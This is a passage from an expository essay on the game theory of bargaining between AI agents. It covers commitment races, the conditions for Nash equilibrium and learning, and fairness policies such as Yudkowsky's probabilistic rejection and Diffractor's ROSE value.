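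The threshold of one third also holds only if Alice considers just Bob's yielding and stubborn programs. Suppose she thinks that, with probability r, he submits a program that punishes stubbornness by choosing Slot 2 against "always Slot 1" and Slot 1 against everything else. She could then submit a program that chooses Slot 1 against the punishing program and Slot 2 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1 + 2r. Insisting on Slot 1 is still worth 3q, so it is better only if q is above (1 + 2r)/3. If r is 0.2, the threshold rises to about 47%. If r is 0.4 or more, stubbornness is never her best choice. But Alice may doubt that Bob would use the punishing program, because it gives her the better slot whenever she is flexible.

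### Commitment races

The worry that agents might commit too readily is older than DiGiovanni's argument. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) tried to generalise discussions that went back to 2009. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was concerned with "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care about history. For example, such an agent ignores whether someone's past malice led to its present options.

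Kokotajlo described these agents as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they think might give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate the terms. "First" here refers to the order in which each agent learns about others, not to clock time. Each agent submits to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. It therefore wants to commit while it still knows little, although all the agents would be better off if they learned more before committing.

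In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One treats a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war because each has bound itself to punish what the other considers a reasonable request.

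Kokotajlo called his claims vaguely stated and weakly held, and he didn't claim that such disasters were the default outcome. He argued that the stakes justified more thought about prevention. Responding to the objection that an AGI would see the danger, he said that the pressure to commit would make it act sooner than was otherwise wise, when it might not yet be as clever as its critics in the ways that mattered.

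*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes this time pressure (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The post argues that an agent loses little by thinking for a long time, as long as it commits before reading the other agent's commitment. The agent could also attach graded penalties to its demand, so that a small overlap between demands does limited damage. In the post's example, two agents that each commit to taking 51% of a pie end up with 47% each.

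Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. A careful agent might make an exception and yield to any opponent that had bound itself to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. The agent would avoid some fights, and the exception wouldn't seem to encourage ultimatums, since it rewards only opponents that didn't know about it. But agents would then benefit from binding themselves in ignorance, so the race may start again. The yielding program in the Scheduling Game makes a similar exception, because it yields only to a program that ignores it.

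DiGiovanni says that the idea of commitment races can be helpful but has associations his argument doesn't need. In his argument, Alice and Bob may think for as long as they like. They needn't be consequentialists in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, and neither has to commit before the other. They can also include the escape clauses that Kokotajlo's hasty AGIs left out, but Bob deliberately omits them because he expects they would get him a worse deal.

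DiGiovanni explains Bob's choice by asking how Bob expects Alice's program to respond to each option, and which option then looks best to him. DiGiovanni avoids saying that Bob "doesn't want to be exploited" or reasons as if he moves first, since neither phrase explains why Bob would reject a program that backs down. In one respect, DiGiovanni's explanation requires more than Kokotajlo's story. A driver who throws out the steering wheel can frighten anyone who sees it, but Alice's clauses influence Bob only if he thinks she can find out how he chose his program or how it works.

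### No guarantee, but no failure rate

The Scheduling Game refutes the claim that conditional commitments guarantee compatible demands. Both agents can use any program that reads the other's code, and both calculate correctly, yet they still fail to coordinate. Restoring the guarantee would require showing that capable agents never hold beliefs like theirs. The arguments about looking and backing down are less complete, because DiGiovanni examines particular precautions and doesn't prove that every precaution would fail. They do explain why an agent might turn down an available precaution.

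None of this shows how often agents would clash. That would depend on how often they can detect each other's caution, how many would take advantage of it, and what each expects the other to do, which the Scheduling Game assumes. If Alice knew that fewer than a third of agents in Bob's position used the yielding program and the rest were stubborn, she would do better to accept Slot 2. This limits how far stubbornness can spread among agents who know how common it is. But DiGiovanni doubts that they would know, because Bob may have made his past choices in lower-stakes encounters and based them on beliefs about other agents that he has since revised.

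## When risking conflict is rational

An agent in the 40/60 game has to weigh how likely the other agent is to demand 60 against how bad a fight would be. Let r be the probability that Alice assigns to Bob's demanding 60, and let c be what each agent gets from a fight. Demanding 60 then beats the certain 40 when 60(1 − r) + cr > 40, or

r < 20/(60 − c).

The 20 is what she gains from the higher demand if Bob settles for 40, and 60 − c is the gap between her best and worst outcomes. So far she has always got 10 from a fight, so c is 10 and the threshold is 0.4. If a fight destroys the whole resource, c is 0, and if it also destroys things the agents already had, c is negative.

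| Payoff from a fight (c) | Demand 60 if r is below | Average payoff from demanding 60 when r = 0.3 | Chance of a fight when both randomize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 45 | 16% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 42 | 11% |
| −140 | 0.1 | 0 | 1% |

Suppose Alice and Bob each put r, the chance that the other demands 60, at 0.3. If a fight is worth either 10 or 0 to each of them, demanding 60 yields more on average than the 40 they could get for certain, so both demand 60. They are then certain to fight, although each thought the chance was only 30%. If a fight is worth −140, both demand 40 with the same belief.

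Agents thus become more cautious as fights get worse, but no finite loss eliminates the risk of conflict. If her payoff from a fight were −1,940, Alice would still demand 60 as long as she was more than 99% sure that Bob would settle. The prospect of such a bad fight might even help convince her that he would.

The last column describes the symmetric mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each agent demands 60 with a probability equal to the threshold. This leaves the other agent indifferent between its two demands, so neither can gain by changing its demand. These agents still sometimes fight, even though they have accurate beliefs about each other, unlike the pair who put r at 0.3.

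### Preferences that raise the threshold

The formula assumes that Alice cares only about her own share and values every unit equally. Clifton discusses "conflict-prone preferences", such as spite, unforgivingness and a taste for risk, which make an agent more willing to fight or to risk fighting.

If u(x) is the value Alice places on x units, her threshold becomes (u(60) − u(40))/(u(60) − u(c)). Suppose a fight leaves her with c = 10 units. If she likes risk, with u(x) = x², the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.57. If she dislikes risk, with u(x) = √x, it falls to about 0.31. If Alice thinks Bob is as likely to demand 60 as 40, she would take the gamble only in the first case.

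If Alice is spiteful, she values an outcome at her own payoff minus some fraction s of Bob's. When a fight gives each of them 10, her threshold is 0.4/(1 − s). At s = 0.2 the threshold is 0.5, so she will accept an even chance of a fight. At s = 0.6 it reaches 1, because a fight is then worth 10 − 6 = 4 to her, and taking 40 while Bob gets 60 is also worth 40 − 36 = 4. If she is more spiteful than that, she demands 60 whatever she believes about Bob.

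Clifton describes an unforgiving agent as one that would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Suppose Alice resents settling for 40 so much that she values it at only v. Her threshold is (60 − v)/(60 − c), which is 0.6 when v is 30 and reaches 1 when v is no higher than the value of a fight. Two unforgiving agents who prefer different settlements behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit.

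At the extreme, such an agent wants only to minimise Bob's payoff. It prefers fighting to both efficient splits, so no deal is better for both sides, and the fight is not a costly conflict as defined here. Clifton considers these extremes unlikely at first sight and worries more about milder preferences of this kind, which make conflicts with other causes more likely.

Training could produce such preferences. Clifton gives the example of selecting the agents that do best relative to their opponents. An agent that scores itself this way has s = 1. It counts a fight as a tie and yielding to a demand of 60 as a loss by 20 units, so demanding 60 is always better. Clifton also suggests that an AI trained on human preferences might copy biases that make people more quarrelsome than they would want to be on reflection.

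An agent with strong enough preferences of this kind can rationally risk conflict even if its beliefs are perfectly accurate. If both agents have an s above 0.6, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to demand 60. For agents without such preferences, whether it is rational to demand 60 depends on r.

### What rationality alone excludes

Clifton calls an agent rational if it maximises expected utility given its own beliefs, and he points out that this doesn't imply equilibrium. In a 1996 passage that DiGiovanni quotes, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker similarly treats other people's choices as facts about an uncertain world, like the weather or an earthquake. On this view, Alice can use what she knows about Bob's preferences and rationality to predict what he will do, but decisions that involve other agents require no special kind of rationality.

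Suppose Alice and Bob have common knowledge of their rationality, meaning that both are rational, both know this, both know that they know it, and so on. The choices consistent with this are those that remain after eliminating every choice that isn't best under any belief, then every choice that is best only under beliefs that rely on an eliminated choice, and repeating the second step until no more can be eliminated. These choices are called rationalizable, a concept that DiGiovanni and colleagues trace to separate 1984 papers by Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first step eliminates cooperation.

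In the 40/60 game, it rules nothing out. Alice can justify demanding 60 if she expects Bob to demand 40. She can suppose that he demands 40 because he expects her to demand 60, and that he expects this because he thinks she expects 40 from him. The reasoning then repeats, so it never has to assume that anyone is irrational. Bob can justify demanding 60 in the same way. If both do this, they each demand 60 and fight, and each is mistaken only about what the other expects.

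Pearce used this possibility against a common defence of Nash equilibrium, that Alice can work out what Bob will do by imagining herself in his position. This works only if Bob has a single rational choice, and Pearce objected that the defence assumes this without deriving it from rationality. If several choices are reasonable, Alice may prepare for the wrong one.

Other arguments for a low r are bad, even though the resulting belief is rationalizable. Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992) discusses a player who reasons as if the opponent would foresee and respond to any move the player made. In Chicken, this player drives straight on because the other driver would see it coming and swerve, so two drivers who both think this way crash.

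Gibbard traces the mistake to two readings of a conditional. Alice may reasonably believe that if she *is* going to demand 60, Bob already expects it, because she trusts him to have worked out what a rational agent would do. It doesn't follow that if she *were* to demand 60, he would expect it. If the rational choice is 40, he expects 40, and demanding 60 would only surprise him. Gibbard compares this to a test in which someone wins a prize by adding two numbers correctly. They may trust their arithmetic and so believe that whatever total they reach will be right, but they can't make the prize larger by writing down a larger total.

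Subjective equilibrium requires only that each agent's choice be best given that agent's own beliefs, so it includes the case in which Alice and Bob each put r at 0.3 and fight. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that this condition is weaker than both rationalizability and Nash equilibrium. Alice could even expect Bob to do something no rational agent would do.

This weakness is useful for their main purpose, which is to show that agents would use certain safeguards under a wide range of beliefs. The result is stronger if it doesn't require those beliefs to be correct. But the weakness is a drawback for anyone who wants to show that conflict is rational, since almost any gamble is part of some subjective equilibrium.

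A model's conclusions can depend heavily on whether it assumes that agents know each other's strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a 1991 analysis by Matthew Rabin of players who can talk before they choose. If the players know each other's strategies exactly, each is guaranteed at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, which would be 40 in the 40/60 game. Rabin found that this guarantee disappears if their strategies only have to be rationalizable. Talking therefore secures the 40 only if something also makes the players' expectations correct.

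### What the bargainers would have to know

Someone who thinks rational agents wouldn't fight like this has to explain how the agents would come to predict each other's demands correctly. If both agents are rational and each knows what the other will demand, each demand is a best response to the other, so the demands form a Nash equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, start from this observation and look for weaker conditions.

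In their main result for two players, the players' *conjectures* form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities that the player assigns to the other's possible actions, and to "know" something means to assign it probability 1. Neither player has to know what the other will do.

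This rules out the two agents who each put r at 0.3. If Alice knows that Bob sees a 30% chance of her demanding 60, and knows that he is rational, she can calculate that he will demand 60 himself. She can then no longer believe that he will probably settle. Only three pairs of conjectures pass this test when a fight pays 10:

- Alice is sure Bob will demand 60, and Bob is sure she will demand 40.
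- Bob is sure Alice will demand 60, and Alice is sure he will demand 40.
- Each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will demand 60.

With either of the first two pairs, the agents reach an efficient split. With the third, both are indifferent between their demands, and both may happen to demand 60. In Aumann and Brandenburger's interpretation of a mixed strategy, each player makes a definite choice rather than tossing a coin, and the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty about that choice. So a fight remains possible even when all their conditions hold, but the conditions do exclude a fight between two agents who are each confident that the other will back down.

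Aumann and Brandenburger concede that knowing what others will do is a strong assumption, and they ask how anyone could know what others think. In their example, a car buyer knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, so she knows what he expects of her. They say they don't want to make too much of this example. An AI bargainer might similarly know which records its counterpart had studied, but it would also need to know what conclusions the counterpart had drawn from them.

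The requirements are stronger when three or more agents bargain. The agents must have common knowledge of their conjectures and share a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because their information differs. Aumann and Brandenburger give examples in which the result fails if either condition is missing.

In a 1995 passage that DiGiovanni also quotes, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri called common knowledge of beliefs an implausible assumption. She added that such knowledge wouldn't guarantee correct expectations if the players' beliefs were inconsistent to begin with. The two agents at 0.3 may illustrate her point. If they disclosed their beliefs, each would see that the other was about to demand 60 and would want to switch to 40. Each might then foresee the other's switch and want to go back to 60. Aumann and Brandenburger identify beliefs at which this process could stop,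 but their theorem doesn't show that the agents would reach those beliefs.

Agents that can read each other's code still can't always predict each other. Gibbard imagines two robots that play *ampeh*, a Ghanaian children's game in which both players jump and land on one foot. One robot wins if they land on the same foot and the other wins if they don't, and each can see the other's program. They can't both predict each other in time, because then both would win, so at least one must fail to predict the other despite seeing its full program. The 40/60 game involves no such contradiction, since Alice and Bob could both foresee a 60–40 split.

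### Whether experience would correct them

Agents might also learn what to expect from each other. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) study players who face the same opponents in an infinitely repeated game. Each player starts with its own beliefs about the others' strategies and updates them by Bayes' rule. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players use, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

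This is perhaps the best argument that rational agents would stop making incompatible demands. The players don't have to start with correct beliefs or know anything about their opponents' payoffs. Compatibility roughly means only that no player has ruled out in advance something that then happens. Even this condition can fail when the opponent is learning too.

Suppose Alice and Bob play the 40/60 game every day, and each believes that the other demands 60 with a fixed but unknown probability, regardless of past play. Each starts as if it had already seen the other demand 60 on three of ten days. After each day it adds the new observation to this record, and it demands 60 only when the share of 60s in the record is below 0.4.

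They fight on the first two days, which raises the share to 5/12, so both demand 40 on the third day. This lowers the share to 5/13, and on the fourth day both demand 60 again. From the third day on, both demand 60 on the same two days out of every five. They fight 40% of the time and get 28 a day on average, though either could have had 40 a day by always demanding 40. Each agent has correctly learned how often the other demands 60. But neither has considered that the other might also be learning, so neither notices that they always demand 60 together.

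Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, begins with beliefs of this kind and remarks that each player seems certain of being more sophisticated than the opponent. Each thinks the other's behaviour never responds to events, while its own best strategy does respond. The obvious remedy is to consider a wider range of strategies, including ones that learn. Nachbar proves that for a large class of repeated games, no beliefs can meet all of these conditions:

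- *Learnability:* whichever of the considered strategies an opponent uses, the player will come to predict its play.
- *Consistency:* each player has a best strategy among those that its opponent considers possible.
- *Diversity:* the sets of strategies that the players consider are not too narrow or too different from each other.

The proof relies on what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". For any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy such that, if she learned to predict it, her own would no longer be best. If her beliefs include this evil twin, and she would learn to predict it, then her strategy wasn't optimal in the first place. So if beliefs are diverse enough to include the evil twins of all the strategies under consideration, the players' best strategies lie outside that set.

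*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) contains an earlier version of the result. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse in a certain sense, each player chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it wouldn't. The 2003 paper shows that the problem remains when players randomize and only approximately optimize, and *Bayesian learning in repeated games of incomplete information* (Nachbar, 2001) extends the result to players who don't know each other's payoffs.

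Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds, but these results make its condition look more demanding. Before the first encounter, the players' beliefs must already fit together in a way that partly resembles an equilibrium. Rational agents might have such beliefs, but assuming that they do means assuming some of what the theorem was meant to explain.

In defense of equilibrium, *The possibility of Bayesian learning in repeated games* (Norman, 2022) argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because a player needs to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy it considers possible. Norman shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers. So rational agents can learn to play an equilibrium in a significant range of repeated games, though neither Norman nor Nachbar shows that they must.

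Another defence of equilibrium relies less on reasoning. In *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, Mailath (1998) writes that game theory makes two "heroic" assumptions, that every agent is a rational decision maker who understands the world clearly and that agents have correct expectations about others. He finds the traditional reasons for expecting equilibrium unconvincing and looks to evolutionary game theory, in which successful behaviour spreads through a population. He concludes that in a range of settings agents do eventually play a Nash equilibrium.

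Suppose agents from one large population meet at random to play the 40/60 game, and each gets 10 from a fight. If fewer than 40% of them demand 60, the agents demanding 60 earn more than the rest, and others copy them. If more than 40% demand 60, those agents earn less, and the practice declines. The population settles at 40%, the mixed equilibrium, where 16% of encounters still end in a fight. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) found that play in a single population converged closely to the mixed equilibrium in a laboratory version of a similar game. Evolution can therefore make agents' expectations correct on average without making their demands compatible.

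### One encounter with high stakes

This learning and selection takes many rounds of the same game. DiGiovanni is concerned with AIs that may face a bargaining problem unlike any they have met, with much more at stake and fewer rules or institutions to restrain them. He grants that each could have a lot of data about the other's past behaviour, but Bob's view of other agents has changed since then, and DiGiovanni doesn't see how Alice should extrapolate from that data.

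Suppose Alice has seen Bob demand 60 in 30% of a thousand small disputes, in each of which a fight was worth 10. In their next dispute a fight is worth −140, so the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.1. Bob now has more to lose, which might make him more careful, and Alice might then put r, the probability that he demands 60, at 0.05. But he knows that Alice also has more to lose, which might make him bolder, and she might then put r at 0.5. She can't tell from the earlier disputes which estimate is right, because the stakes were lower in all of them.

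This uncertainty alone does not justify the gamble. If Alice considers every value between 0.05 and 0.5 equally plausible, her overall probability that Bob will demand 60 is 0.275. That is below the 0.4 threshold for the small disputes, so she should demand 60 in those. But it is far above the 0.1 threshold for the dangerous dispute, so she should demand 40 there. An agent that is unsure about its counterpart has good reason to be cautious when a fight would be catastrophic. It should take the risk only if it is confident that the other will yield, and DiGiovanni's point about poor data doesn't explain where that confidence would come from.

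Alice could instead try to predict Bob by introspection, assuming that rational agents think alike. This makes a low r hard to maintain. If she concludes that r is 0.3 and plans to demand 60, and Bob reasons as she does, he will demand 60 too. She can remain confident only if she thinks he probably reasons differently.

DiGiovanni thinks this is quite likely. He doubts that all rational agents can predict each other by introspection, and suggests they may fall into several clusters. Members of a cluster reason alike in detail, so they can predict each other this way, but not outsiders. Suppose Alice can't tell which cluster Bob belongs to. She thinks a quarter of agents reason as she does and will demand 60, and that the others demand 60 only 5% of the time. Then r is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.29, and she demands 60 if a fight would leave her with 10. Even if she is right about the population,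 she will have a costly fight whenever she meets a member of her own cluster.

The same calculation is much less favourable to her when the payoff from a fight is −140. To get r below 0.1, she would have to believe that only about one agent in twenty reasons as she does. A rational agent could have evidence that its reasoning was that unusual, but knowing only that minds vary wouldn't be enough.

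DiGiovanni's most distinctive reply is that bargainers have a motive to stay uninformed. Learning the other side's demand can encourage that side to demand more, so an agent may commit before it finds out. The knowledge that would bring the agents to an equilibrium could leave one of them in a worse equilibrium than it hoped for. DiGiovanni knows of no standard argument for Nash equilibrium that explicitly accounts for this incentive.

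He also considers Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the usual tool for agents with private information, an inadequate substitute. It allows Alice to be uncertain about facts such as Bob's strength, but still assumes that she responds correctly to his strategy, meaning how his actions depend on those facts. In DiGiovanni's bargaining problems, she is uncertain about the strategy Bob chooses.

The motive to stay uninformed explains why Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions might fail even between agents that could easily meet them. But it doesn't mean that Alice's r is low. An agent that avoids learning its counterpart's demand may still think there is a 60% chance that the demand is high, in which case the agent should demand 40. It also doesn't have to avoid general evidence, such as how often agents of various kinds have backed down in the past.

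DiGiovanni also rejects the defence that agents are observed to play equilibria. He replies that people routinely depart from equilibrium predictions even in games far simpler than a choice among conditional commitments. That would undermine an empirical argument for equilibrium, but human mistakes are weak evidence about what a more capable reasoner could rationally believe.

### How much each side has established

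Alice can demand 60 and end up in a fight even when she and Bob have common knowledge of their rationality. This standard, rationalizability, is stricter than the most lenient sense of "rational", in which any belief will do. The arguments for equilibrium don't contradict this result, because they all add something to rationality, such as knowledge of the other's conjecture, long experience combined with suitable starting beliefs, or selection over many encounters.

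Defenders of equilibrium have shown that Alice's belief is sometimes unreasonable given her evidence. If she knows that Bob is rational and expects her to back down, she can't reasonably expect him to back down. But DiGiovanni has good reasons to doubt that AI bargainers would always have such knowledge, so we can't assume that reasonable agents will avoid the gamble. Ordinary evidence about a varied population can justify risking a moderately damaging fight. Risking a catastrophic one takes much greater confidence that the other side will back down, and DiGiovanni hasn't shown what evidence would make that confidence reasonable.

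Neither side has shown that rationality *requires* agents with ordinary preferences to risk conflict. It does require this of an agent so spiteful or unforgiving that it would rather fight than accept 40, but such an agent isn't playing Chicken, where each player would rather yield than fight.

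## Whether capable agents would settle on the same fair demand

So far Alice and Bob have risked a fight because neither knows what the other will demand. Good enough reasoners might not have this problem. Each could work out the same fair division on its own and demand exactly that, without exchanging a word. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Capable agents reason alike about bargaining.
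2. Each knows this, so it expects the other's choice to mirror its own.
3. When choices mirror each other, the best demand is the one that splits the resource evenly.

The third premise is easy to check if agents can demand any share, not only 40 or 60. If both demand 60, they fight and get 10 each, and if both demand 45, they waste 10 units. They do best when both demand 50. The first two premises are harder to defend.

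### From exact copies to similar agents

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100, and both know that they run the same program on the same information. Bob will reach the same conclusion as Alice, so she can't get 60 while he settles for 40, and they both demand 50.

This result doesn't depend much on the copies' decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it brings about, while some other theories also take into account that a copy will make the same choice. Two copies that follow causal decision theory defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can still agree when they bargain, because 50 is the only definite demand that is a best reply to itself. If Alice planned to demand 60, she would predict 60 from Bob and want to switch to 40.

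However, copies need a fair option to choose. If the rules allow only 40 or 60 and there is no coin both can see, their best strategy is to demand 60 with probability 1/5, each randomizing independently. They then average 42, instead of the 40 they would get by always demanding 40, but they fight 4% of the time.

Two copies of an agent that bargain for different clients have different information, since each has its own instructions and documents. Agents from different developers may share even less. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni distinguishes an agent's decision theory from its decision procedure, the whole process by which it turns evidence into a choice. Two agents can share the same theory as an ideal and still model the situation differently, focus on different evidence about other agents, or use different shortcuts in their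 calculations.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob share a decision theory and all their data, including reports on how a fight would go. Both use the Nash bargaining solution to decide what is fair. With 100 units to divide, it gives Alice 50 + (d_A − d_B)/2, where d_A and d_B are what Alice and Bob would get if bargaining failed. Alice's model predicts that a fight would leave her with 20 units and Bob with nothing, so she calculates that her fair share is 60 and demands it. Bob's model predicts the reverse, so he demands 60 too. Their demands total 120 units, which is more than there is to divide.

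DiGiovanni argues that such differences might persist even as agents improve, because how well a bargaining method works depends on the other agents it meets. For many other kinds of problem, DiGiovanni accepts that improving agents would converge, since one way of reasoning is presumably the best. But if two systems each learned to bargain among agents who usually gave way, both would have learned to insist on their demands, and they would fight when they met. Agents might also face a high-stakes negotiation well before their reasoning has had time to converge.

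An agent also does not always want to be predictable in this way. If Alice is fairly sure that Bob will concede to a high demand, she has a reason to make her reasoning less like his, so that her demanding 60 no longer implies that he will demand 60 too.

The similarity doesn't have to be perfect, though. Say Alice thinks Bob will mirror her demand with probability m and will otherwise settle for 40. Demanding 60 is then worth 60 − 50m on average, while demanding 50 is worth 50, so the fair demand is better once m exceeds 1/5. If a fight is worth −140 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 1/20. Even a modest chance of being mirrored can therefore make an agent moderate its demand, provided that its decision theory gives weight to mirroring. But two agents may estimate m differently and so make different demands.

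### Rejecting unfair offers just often enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed a policy for agents that can't count on the other side being fair. It is easiest to see in the ultimatum game, in which Bob proposes how to divide 100 units and Alice accepts or rejects his proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing.

If Alice accepts anything above zero, Bob will demand 99. If she rejects any offer that leaves her less than 50, he does best to demand 50, but she gets nothing whenever someone demands more anyway. Yudkowsky's policy is to accept unfair proposals some of the time. If 50 is the fair share, Alice accepts any demand x above 50 with probability just under 50/x. She accepts a demand of 60, for example, with probability just under 5/6, so Bob averages just under 60 × 5/6 = 50 and gains nothing by asking for more than his fair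 share.

| Bob demands | Alice accepts with probability just under | Alice's average payoff | Her payoff if she always refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 33 | 0 |
| 70 | 71% | 21 | 0 |
| 80 | 63% | 12.5 | 0 |
| 90 | 56% | 5.6 | 0 |

How often Alice has to reject a demand of 60 depends on how bad a fight would be. If a fight leaves each agent with 10, as in the 40/60 game, she has to reject the demand slightly more than one time in five. If a fight is worth −140, one time in twenty is enough, because even a small chance of that outcome cancels what Bob would gain.

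Bob can't get around the policy by committing early, because Alice responds only to the size of his demand. Yudkowsky concludes that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. Alice avoids this mistake because, although she usually gives in to a committed opponent, nobody gains by committing against her.

But Bob may sincerely believe that 60 is his fair share, perhaps because he put more into the venture. If Alice made an exception for sincere demands, everyone would have a reason to claim sincerity, so she still rejects his demand just over one time in six, and then both get nothing. Bob could avoid this by asking for 50, but by his own standard he would be rewarding Alice for an unfair claim. If Alice proposes and asks for 50, Bob applies the same policy. He considers 40 her fair share, so he accepts with probability just under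 40/50 and rejects her just over one time in five.

The policy therefore makes conflict between honest agents less frequent without eliminating it. If Bob proposes, they are more likely than not to have at least one conflict in four dealings. Yudkowsky expects people who play this way repeatedly to converge on a shared idea of fairness, which would make rejections rarer, but this doesn't help two agents who meet only once.

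Whether Alice's policy deters Bob also depends on who else he might meet. She rejects 60 just often enough to make it no better for him than 50, so if some other agents always accept 60 and Bob can't tell them apart from her, he does better on average by demanding 60. In the comments on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky raises this problem for an earlier policy of his and says the penalty has to be steep enough to outweigh a few exploitable agents. In the ultimatum game, if 10% of agents always accept 60, the others must reject it about 19% of the time to deter it. If 30% always accept it, the others must reject it about 24% of the time, so more sincere disagreements end with both sides getting nothing. If more than five in six always accept it, the remaining agents couldn't deter the demand even by always refusing.

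DiGiovanni uses the name "Fair Policy" for the general idea of committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He thinks it would solve bargaining only if virtually all capable agents adopted it, or if an agent that adopted it could count on its counterpart to choose a best reply. He finds neither plausible. Alice doesn't choose her policy in response to Bob's, since that would let him exploit her, so she shouldn't be very confident that Bob will choose his in response to hers. He may have fixed his demand at 60 because he expected most agents to accept it. In that case, her rejections leave them both worse off and come too late to change his mind.

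### Conceding in steps

Yudkowsky's earlier policy, in the 2013 post itself, avoids outright refusal in more cases. In one of its examples, Alice and another agent would each get 12 from the fair outcome and 8 if they failed to agree. The other agent will accept only a deal that gives it 14 and Alice 9. If Alice agreed, every agent that could predict her would offer her the same deal. But she could safely agree to 10 for herself and 11 for the other agent, because the other agent would then get less than the 12 it could have had from the fair outcome.

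Alice can therefore prepare a list of outcomes, each worse for her than the last and also slightly worse for Bob. Yudkowsky's illustration starts at (100, 100) and continues with (98, 99) and (96, 98), with the agent's own payoff first. Bob makes a list in the same way, starting from what he considers fair, and they take an outcome where the lists meet. If the lists never meet, both agents get what they would have got without a deal.

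Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units. Alice considers a 50–50 split fair, while Bob thinks he should get 60 and Alice 40. Each takes one unit off the other's share for every five units they give up. Their lists meet where Alice gets 37.5 and Bob gets 47.5. Alice has given up 12.5 of the 50 she thought fair and taken 2.5 off Bob's 50. Bob has given up 12.5 of his 60 and taken 2.5 off Alice's 40. They avoid a fight but leave 15 units unused, and Bob gets less than the 50 he would have got by sharing Alice's view.

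In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed removing the penalty, so that each agent gets what the other considers its fair share. Alice would get 40 and Bob 50, which is better for both. Another commenter objected that Alice's payoff would then no longer depend on how much she allowed Bob, so slight spite or a small error would be enough for her to allow him less. Yudkowsky's penalty gives each agent a reason to be generous to the other.

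The procedure takes each agent's idea of fairness as given. Yudkowsky calls the fair outcome "magical" because he assumes a definition without supplying one. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which formalises and generalises his proposal, likewise gives each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The procedure therefore allows agents to disagree about fairness, but if one of them has an extreme view, their lists may have no outcome in common.

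An agent who is confident that the other will yield may also decline to take part in the procedure. In the 40/60 game, where a fight is worth 10, Bob can commit to a flat demand of 60 instead of making a list. If he thinks Alice will yield with probability y, his expected payoff is 10 + 50y, compared with 47.5 from the procedure, so he does better by opting out if y is above 3/4.

Bob may also expect, as DiGiovanni's Clippy did, that the procedure would embolden the other agent. If Alice were emboldened and started her list by claiming 60 as her fair share, the lists would meet at 35 each. Bob would get more by accepting 40, so he would have no reason to take part.

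Alice could promise not to raise her claim if Bob participates. DiGiovanni considers this a natural solution but thinks the promise is hard to verify. Bob would have to check what Alice would have demanded if he had refused, allowing for anything else that might have influenced her in the meantime. Whether the promise works also depends on what she infers about him from his decision to participate.

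### A standard that ignores threats

Agents might disagree less if one definition of fairness were clearly better than the rest. In 2022, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor proposed a candidate, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. It is meant to divide the gains from cooperation without rewarding an agent for being able to hurt others.

Suppose Bob owns a computer that can run one of two jobs. The first is worth 41 to him and 10 to Alice, and the second is worth 30 to him and 50 to her. On his own he would choose the first, although the second is worth more in total. So Alice pays him 11 to run the second, which leaves him with 41 and her with 39. This split is the ROSE value in the simple case where only Bob can act and Alice can only pay.

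Suppose Bob can also use the computer to attack Alice, which would be worth 35 to him and −100 to her. An older solution, the CoCo value, bases an agent's share partly on how far it could get ahead of the other in an all-out fight. The attack option would raise Bob's share from 55.5 to 107.5 and leave Alice with −27.5. The ROSE value remains 41 and 39, since Bob would never choose to attack for its own sake.

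When both agents can act, an agent's ROSE value is the average of what it would get over every order in which the agents could have the initiative. The agent with the initiative would pick the move that lets it extract the most, assuming that the other will respond by looking after only its own payoff. In the 40/60 game, the agent with the initiative gets 60 and the other gets 40, so each has a ROSE value of 50.

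Diffractor's solution has limits even as a standard. It protects against an agent that merely acquires the power to do harm, but agents can still gain from some conditional threats. And where agents can't transfer money to each other, a game may have several ROSE points, so the agents still have to bargain over which one to use. Diffractor suggests applying the method again to that choice, hoping that each round will leave less to argue about.

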